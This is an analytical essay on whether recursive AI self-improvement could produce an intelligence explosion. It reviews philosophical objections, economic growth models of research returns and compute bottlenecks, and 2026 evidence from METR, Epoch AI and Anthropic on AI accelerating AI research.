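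The table doesn't show how long each generation takes, so 49 generations could take a week or a thousand years. Chalmers addresses speed with a separate argument by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. If AI systems design the chips they run on, faster chips let them design faster. Each doubling of speed then takes half as long as the last, so in theory speed reaches infinity in a finite time. But if chip speeds stopped rising at the start of an intelligence explosion, the explosion could be slow enough for governments to follow.

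Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad makes two objections in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). First, this is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of AI. Second, Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people at the time may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. Both objections seem right. Turing's machines also couldn't design anything, so the example doesn't include even one full cycle of self-improvement.

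A proportional gain is also hard to define, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Walsh points out that exponential growth on one scale is linear on a logarithmic one, and Chalmers admits that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another on which it fails. Chalmers asks for a measure that fits our intuitions, but our intuitions about machines far above the human level are weak evidence.

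The same difficulty affects the evidence against him. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

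Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that growth in hardware is not growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

### A faster society or a more intelligent one

Solomonoff's argument is about speed, and a faster society may be no more intelligent than before. Hutter imagines a society of software minds in a virtual world that runs on ever-improving computers. If the extra computing power speeds up the whole virtual world equally, the inhabitants notice no change within it, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If they can see the outside world, it appears to slow down.

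People outside see the inhabitants speed up until nobody can follow them. For a while, the outsiders can record them and play the recordings in slow motion. Eventually they may see only noise, because an advanced society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks random. Neither side observes anyone becoming more intelligent, so Hutter asks in what sense an intelligence explosion has happened.

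The society could instead use the computing power to create more minds, but each would be no more intelligent than before. A larger society might invent things faster and might even behave like a more intelligent whole, as an ant colony does, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is. The society could also speed up the minds without speeding up their surroundings. The minds would have longer to think about each event and should make better decisions, but they would get less new information for each hour of thought, which may limit how much they gain.

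Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, similarly argues that a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. Vinge acknowledged the problem when Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on an email list, replying that faster copies of human minds would have only "weak superhumanity". But the dog fails because it can't play chess at any speed, whereas an AI system might already be able to do research. If such a system ran a thousand times faster than a person, it would get through a century of thinking in about five weeks.

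The economist Robin Hanson raised a harder problem in the same debate. He argued that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had then become vastly faster without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney answered that computers might still do too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference. That was a reasonable answer in 1998, but Hanson's history suggests that progress depends on more than thinking speed.

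It may matter little to people outside the virtual society whether it is intelligent or just fast. A thousandfold increase in speed could change the world too quickly for them to predict or control, which is enough for a singularity. Hutter also describes an outward explosion, in which the virtual society turns more and more matter into computers. Outsiders would certainly notice having to compete with it for resources.

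### Objections that would rule an explosion out

An intelligence explosion is impossible if intelligence has a ceiling near the human level. Hutter illustrates how a ceiling could exist with a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games. Nobody in that world can do better than perfect play, so intelligence can't explode however fast the players think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, although no real computer could find it by searching every line to the end.

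For the real world, Hutter uses a measure he helped develop, which scores an agent between 0 and 1 by how well it achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Intelligence can't grow without limit on this scale, and one theoretical agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but better and better agents could approach it.

An upper limit on intelligence would prevent an explosion only if people are already close to it. If the limit is far above the human level, the explosion would still happen but would end at some point. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the maximum, and Hutter also doubts that people are close to it, though he can't rule it out. Walsh agrees that there is no reason to think people are near the limit, but sees no more reason to think it is far above them. The objection would defeat the argument for an explosion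 if people were near the limit, but nobody has shown that they are.

Walsh also appeals to the theory of computation. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that better computers hardly help. If each extra item doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. Other problems are undecidable, meaning no program can solve every case. But these limits apply to people too. A machine could be far more intelligent than any person without being able to solve every problem, so this objection does not rule out an explosion.

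One of the strongest objections, according to Walsh, is that a system may be good at a task but unable to make itself better at it. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to get better at learning, and raw scores on IQ tests have risen only slowly over the past century. As of 2016, neural networks that recognised speech and images had not improved the algorithms behind them. If all AI systems were like this, the loop of self-improvement would never start.

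But when the task is AI research, being good at the task means being able to improve AI. Unlike a speech recogniser, a language model can do some of this work, because it can write code. Walsh's objection then becomes a question about how good AI systems are at research, which researchers can measure. The answer could still be discouraging. In the 1998 debate, Vinge ranked "no Singularity" as the second most likely outcome, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

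Riemer and Peter, who wrote the University of Sydney commentary on Altman's remark, make the related objection that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, stay fixed after its release. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) explains that neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge when they train on something new, which is one reason companies don't let a released model keep learning. A language model can use new information in a conversation, but this has no lasting effect on it.

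But the loop can run through successive models, as it does in Chalmers's argument, where no system has to change itself. A frozen model could write code, design experiments and produce training data for its successor. The successor could then train on the old and new material together, and Erden notes that networks that learn several tasks in parallel don't lose the earlier ones. Frozen weights do slow the loop, because each turn requires a new training run, which takes chips and time. So the objection rules out a released model that rewrites its own weights overnight, but not an explosion over several generations of models.

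Diminishing returns could also make an explosion impossible, and this objection has the most evidence of those discussed here. Walsh says that progress on most AI systems has been easy at first and then very difficult. He also quotes Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who described a "complexity brake": the more scientists understand about a natural system such as the mind, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further.

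If each gain is half the last, as in the right-hand column of the table, no amount of time or computing power leads to superintelligence. If gains shrank more slowly, with each equal to 10 per cent divided by the generation number (10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take about 620 generations to double. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on how quickly returns to research fall, not just on whether they fall.

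### Objections that leave it unproven

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes only the assumption that their intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate. In a model that Bostrom uses, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. This result depends on Bostrom's assumption that a system becomes easier to improve as it gets more intelligent. Thorstad replies that the history of chip-making suggests the opposite.

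Thorstad thinks such claims are unlikely to begin with and so need strong evidence. Fast growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to infinity by 2026, but the United Nations now expects the population to level off at about 11 billion. Research gets harder as people make the easy discoveries. The size of atoms and the cost of factories limit improvements in chips. A single bottleneck can also slow everything down. For example, if engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a program's work without limit but not the remaining tenth, the program would run at most ten times faster.

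He acknowledges that none of this makes a singularity physically impossible. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict one, and he is right that Chalmers and Bostrom haven't met it. But the starting probability should be higher than he suggests, because the long acceleration of economic growth before 1960 is at least one precedent, even though it ended.

The version of the singularity he argues against is also unusually strong, with machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Walsh rejects runaway growth too, yet in 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and superhuman AI might be all that Vinge's singularity requires.

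Walsh also complains that people treat the human level as a special point after which growth takes off. Human intelligence is a range, he says, and nobody explains which part of it a machine has to pass. It has to be better at designing AI than its own designers, who at the start are people. But he is right that defenders often assume, without proving it, that people are intelligent enough to build such a machine. He concludes that it is "far from inevitable" that they are, though the assumption may still be correct.

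Others object that intelligence is not a single quantity. A person can be good at mathematics and bad at judging character, and some critics think it makes no sense to call a machine more intelligent than people in general. Others go further and think intelligence belongs more to societies than to individuals. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak and complained, in an article for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, that Chalmers wouldn't define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and mice, which assumes that machines, people and mice can all be measured on one scale.

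Chalmers answers that the argument doesn't need the concept of intelligence. It needs only some ability G such that people can build machines with more G than they have, and an increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to build machines with G. Programming might be an example. If each generation multiplies G by at least δ, then after n generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level, as in the table, and so G explodes.

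Chalmers's argument also requires that increases in G improve other abilities people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and they might not. A chess program that designed ever better chess programs would cause an explosion only in chess ability. Chalmers suggests that even if programming skill doesn't make a machine good at science, it may make the machine good at building other machines that are. This is plausible for abilities that a computer can test quickly, such as proving theorems, but much less so for political judgement, because the results of a decision can take decades to appear. The objection therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but leaves uncertain which abilities would improve.

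*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) argues that neither rational argument nor observation supports belief in the singularity, and that those who hold it are therefore fideists, people who believe on faith. Some philosophers, notably Kierkegaard, have defended fideism in religion, but the Bringsjords doubt that anyone should take it seriously.

The charge fits Good's "unquestionably" and Kurzweil's talk of destiny, but not Chalmers, who sets out premises that anyone can dispute, names the weakest one himself, and concludes only that people should take the possibility very seriously. Companies that train AI models can also now check the proportionality thesis against observation in a way that wasn't possible in 2011. If it holds for current methods, each generation of models should contribute at least as much to the next as the previous generation did.

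## Diminishing returns, scarce computing power and the condition for runaway growth

Self-improving AI leads to runaway growth only if better AI increases the amount of research faster than research gets harder. Economists have an equation for how research gets harder, and several have recently extended it to research done by AI. The extended equation replaces Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which has no agreed unit, with a number that people can at least try to measure.

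### The growth equation

Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI systems can do with a given set of chips. If engineers find a way to run the same model on half the chips, A doubles. Let R be research effort, which for now is the number of people working on AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adapts an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Without a constant that only sets the unit of time, it is:

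dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 per cent faster, because many of them try the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep software growing by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the same researchers make smaller and smaller percentage gains, because each discovery can be made only once. AI companies have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and can't gain from doing it again.

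The ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, is the number of times software doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

While people do the research, any positive β means that growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. If AI takes over all the research and runs on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A lets those chips do twice as much research, so R grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β), which is a percentage growth rate of A^(λ−β). This rate rises as software improves only if λ is greater than β, which means that r is above 1.

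The table shows how many months each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| First ten together | 19.8 | 60 | 6,138 |
| All together | 20.5 | no finite total | no finite total |

With r = 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months, so this is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, every doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers but makes each of them a quarter as productive, so the next doubling takes twice as long, and ten doublings take about 500 years.

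### Why physical limits end the runaway case

Software can't improve forever. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, note that no program will get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. In their model, built for the research group Forethought, r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at a ceiling.

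Davidson and Houlden put this ceiling between 10^6 and 10^16 times above the first AI that can do all AI research. They base the estimate partly on a comparison with the brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10^24 calculations. If that first AI takes 10^28 to train, software could improve 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as people do. Human learning probably isn't optimal either, since nobody lives long enough to give a brain all the data it could use. Davidson and Houlden admit that much of this is guesswork.

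If r starts at 2 and the ceiling is a millionfold improvement (20 doublings), their rule makes the doublings speed up until the eleventh and twelfth, which take about 18 days each, and then slow down. Software improves about 30,000-fold in just over two years, but the nineteenth doubling takes four years and the twentieth more than sixty. Growth slows well before it could become infinite, though by then it may already have been fast enough for a singularity.

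Davidson and Houlden's own forecast is milder. They think that once AI does all AI research, there is about a 60 per cent chance that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years. They assume that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) presents the best-known evidence that research productivity is falling. It defines research productivity as the growth rate in a field divided by the effective number of researchers working on it, and measures it for computer chips, crop yields, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy. For the economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the United States had to double its research effort every 13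 years to keep growing at the same rate. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

These findings are good evidence that β is above zero, but they don't show that β is greater than λ, which would be needed to rule out runaway growth. In the r = 2 column of the table, research productivity falls by 29 per cent with every doubling of software, but progress still accelerates because the number of AI researchers also doubles.

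The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew roughly 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5. In the US economy, income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years and research effort every 13 years, which gives an r of about 0.4. Research productivity fell in both cases, but r was far above 1 for chips and well below 1 for the economy.

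Chip-making had an r of 5 but didn't explode, because people were still doing the research and better chips didn't increase the number of chip engineers. So the history of chips, which Thorstad uses as evidence against the singularity, doesn't show what would happen if the product did its own research.

The value of r also depends on what counts as progress. If a chip with four times as many transistors is only twice as useful, then r for usefulness is 2.5 instead of 5. For self-improving AI, progress should be measured by how much research the AI can do, and nobody has a good measure of that.

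In late 2026, the dispute still centres on falling productivity. The economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, describes an analysis in which Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. They're right that this lowers the odds, but costs should rise whenever β is positive, including when r = 2.

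### How large r is for AI

When growth is steady, r is the number of times software doubles in a year divided by the number of times research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that AI efficiency has doubled about 1.33 times a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 1.24 times, so r is 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. He also collects central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

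Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They start with 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. They double it because more efficient software also lets companies train more capable models, then raise it to about 4 to include improvements that engineers make after a model's main training. They then cut it to 3 because the compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find new techniques, and to 1.2 because returns usually get worse over time. Without the doubling, the same adjustments would give about 0.6.

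The outcomes for r just above 1 and just below 1 also differ less than the word "explosion" suggests. Under the table's assumptions, software improves a thousandfold in 38 months if r is 1.2, and in about ten years if r is 0.83.

A more basic weakness is that the equation treats quantity as a substitute for quality. As Tadepalli points out, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A million copies of a mediocre AI researcher may never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

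Tadepalli's own model therefore has two conditions. AI has to get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough that work only people can do doesn't slow overall progress. His central estimate for the second condition is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, so he thinks efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When he draws the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases, though he warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. His model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for training and experiments.

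### The compute bottleneck

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. If the supply of chips is fixed, a huge number of these systems may end up waiting for the same few experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Let L be AI labour and K the compute for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights, effective research is 2LK/(L + K). With K fixed at 1, ten times as much labour gives 20/11, or about 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of labour can more than double it.

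The next table shows what happens to effective research at other elasticities, still with equal weights and fixed compute.

| Increase in AI labour | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 caps research effort, but the cap rises steeply as the elasticity approaches 1, from 16 times the starting level at 0.8 to 512 times at 0.9. So a bottleneck could rule out a true explosion and still allow a very large burst of progress.

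Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the condition for runaway growth. If the elasticity is above 1, r must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, only half of λ counts, so r must exceed 2. (Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, but their figure of 1.2 already includes this reduction.) If the elasticity is below 1, growth can run away only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

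### The dispute over the elasticity

Forethought's researchers are more optimistic about how much AI labour can do with fixed compute. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that a software explosion is plausible. Davidson and Houlden then imagined an AI company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much labour. Under their formula, software progress would be 15 times as fast if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1, with some allowance for duplicated work, but less than twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5 and the two are weighted equally.

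Both views are plausible. Abundant labour could make better use of scarce compute, since researchers with more time to think could choose their experiments more carefully and run them at a smaller scale. But they eventually have to test their ideas on large models, and those tests take a lot of compute however carefully they are planned.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily compute can replace researchers, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so if it can easily replace people, the companies should have used much more of it per employee. This test gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would leave an intelligence explosion possible.

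In a second test, they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment got more expensive even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

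Taking model size into account changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if size were irrelevant. That is one point in favour of the second test, but the data are too weak to support either figure. There are only 27 observations, some pay figures come from job adverts and websites such as Glassdoor, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

The compute figures are less reliable. Whitfill and Wu relied on one news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, later estimated that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. The two estimates may use different definitions of research. A wrong ratio would not matter if it were equally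 wrong every year, but if the ratio is uncertain even for 2024, there is little reason to think it stayed the same for a decade.

An elasticity near zero is also hard to reconcile with the past. If the ratio was constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, the number of large experiments a company could run didn't grow. If extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments, effective research was then flat for ten years while software kept improving exponentially. β would then be about zero, meaning that ideas in AI hadn't been getting harder to find. Few people on either side believe that, so it's more likely that the ratio changed or that labour can partly replace experiments.

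Davidson and Houlden also cite interviews in which AI researchers guessed that they would make progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. The formula for an elasticity of 0.5 gives a slowdown of 82 per cent, so these researchers evidently think a lack of compute limits progress less than the formula implies. Their guesses are weak evidence about the effect of a 900-fold increase in labour, though, because nobody has worked in a company that has had one.

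Several researchers writing for Epoch AI have been more sceptical. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. Epoch's model of how AI will affect the economy uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, with a range up to 0.83. Tadepalli uses the same 0.61 in his own model, where an explosion is still possible because AI keeps taking over tasks from people. However, such models base these figures on how machines replace workers across the economy, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

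Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill called for experiments in another Epoch article that year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Using AI labour in place of human labour would be cheaper, as would asking managers how much more they could do with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The paper, to which Whitfill and Wu also contributed, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

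### Time, data and the supply of chips

Experiments also take time. In the r = 2 example, the eighth doubling takes 16 days, which is too short for a three-month training run. Davidson and Houlden answer that a company can use some of its efficiency gains to train models faster, because software that is twice as efficient can train the same model in half the time. They say their main conclusions hold when they include this. But faster training doesn't help with tests that depend on the outside world, such as finding out whether a business plan works.

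Data could run short as well. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge that most improvements in algorithms are really improvements in data. Companies can gain only once from filtering bad text out of the training data. But AI could help produce large numbers of practice problems for AI systems, at least in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these fields than across all fields.

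Progress could also come in spurts. If AI can improve only some of the processes in training a model, the others eventually become the bottleneck. The loop might meet the condition for acceleration for a while and then stop meeting it, so a value of r measured during the spurt would be misleading.

Some improvements in algorithms may depend on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent advances have helped large models much more than small ones. If better algorithms help only at larger scales, software progress with a fixed stock of chips will eventually stall, however clever the AI researchers are. But researchers may have found these algorithms because they kept getting bigger computers to design for, and they might have found others if compute had stopped growing.

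In reality the stock of chips is growing. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, which makes r = 1 a less important threshold. If AI does all the research, experiments aren't a bottleneck, and r is below 1, then in the growth equation software settles into a steady growth rate r/(1 − r) times that of hardware. Software would double every seven months if r = 0.5 and about every seven weeks if r = 0.8, without any runaway loop in the software itself.

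If experiments are a strict bottleneck, software grows only r times as fast as hardware. With an r of 1.2, software doubles about every six months. The pace then depends on how quickly companies can build chip factories, power stations and data centres. At the recent rate, computing capacity would grow a thousandfold in under six years, which investors may be unable to pay for unless AI makes the economy much bigger. AI might do so, since AI companies already spend some of what they earn on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this economic feedback loop and expect it to be slower than the software loop.

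## Evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much their models help build the next ones, and outsiders checked a few of those figures. If AI is already driving its own progress, it should be improving faster than before, and its research work should be the reason.

### Whether AI is improving faster

Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Its growth hasn't clearly sped up again since. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average rise in the best score since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

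The acceleration of 2024 came at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of them, while the fourth showed no acceleration. AI systems could do very little research in 2024, so people must have produced most of this acceleration. A faster rise in the index is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

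The index also has no natural unit. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model used to calculate the scores, so a figure like "90 per cent faster" depends on that model too.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then estimates how long a task has to take them before a model fails at it half the time. This length, the model's time horizon, was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and about 3.5 hours for GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March cut the recent values by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

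METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March and reported its time horizon only as "at least 16 hours". METR calls any value above that unreliable because its current tasks aren't long enough. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. The horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up in the rest of 2026, when most of the claims about self-improvement appeared.

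Mythos did look like a jump at the time. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought Anthropic might be starting to pull away but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was one data point, and Anthropic might have made it with an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its own AI research Claude does. By its count, Claude "led" less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August, with people supervising. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own Claude models to make these ratings.

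Even if the ratings are right, the effect on progress could be modest. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, people worked as before, and tasks were done one after another, a project would take 74 per cent as long, making research about 35 per cent faster. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the other 74 per cent.

Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The newsletter thezvi quotes this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as one of several methods that point to similar dates. But the trend covers only six months, which is too short to tell whether automation will level off at 40 per cent of the work or at 100. Companies also tend to automate the easiest work first.

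Counts of computer code are even less informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged and that each engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before. Anthropic added that the second figure almost certainly overstated the real gain. A researcher's note that METR (2026) published in July suggests three reasons: AI may write twice as much code as a person would to do the same job, much of the extra code may be of little use, and some staff may write programs with AI because it's fun.

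OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to research. According to Help Net Security, a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. The system therefore still takes up the time of the people it is meant to replace, though needing supervision is normal for an intern. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), also read OpenAI's data as showing little improvement on real research tasks.

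*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) describes an independent test by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar outcome when they repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

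Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question, but the result fits the company figures fairly well. The agents could build and run experiments, but they fell short in choosing experiments that would settle the question and in interpreting the results. If that judgement is a fixed part of the work, it limits how fast the research as a whole can go.

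### Faster researchers and faster progress

METR (2026) surveyed people who use AI at work and published the results in May. The typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but thought it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Participants estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable in March 2027.

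Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. That was twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little thought. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and cited research showing that people judge such effects badly.

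Even an accurate figure for individual productivity wouldn't show how much faster AI progresses, because research also needs computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if all staff did everything four times as fast, AI progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. The METR note on code has a slightly higher estimate, a guess that progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive.

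These two guesses give a rough way to check the Slack polls. If the same relationship held at higher levels, staff who were 12 times as productive would make progress 2.7 to 4 times as fast. No measurement of Anthropic's progress has a central estimate anywhere near that, so either the employees were exaggerating or the extra work runs into a bottleneck much sooner than these guesses imply.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

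The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, staffing, and spending on running AI agents. The team also interviewed about 15 employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

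METR's figure differs from Epoch's public index partly because the two cover different models. METR included models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that these newer models are why METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 document, published a few weeks before METR's report, gave a figure of at least 1.5. These three figures don't establish a trend, since they partly reflect which models went into the calculation.

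Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. That drop could mean that Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals have or, as METR itself noted, that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow and it has been catching up. METR also warned that AECI covers tasks that a computer can grade, and that companies may be improving faster at those than at the messier work that fills most jobs.

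METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thinks other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025. Employees told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't public. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full, he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also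 promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

That reason is plausible, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. According to thezvi, at least some of METR's staff hadn't anticipated the substantial acceleration it found, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. METR's conclusion is more believable because those staff changed their minds after seeing private data.

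### Why 80 per cent need not mean a doubling

According to Anthropic's public report in August, AI has sped up the company's research substantially, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This is compatible with the 80 per cent in METR's report, which is AI's share of the acceleration and can be large even when the acceleration is small.

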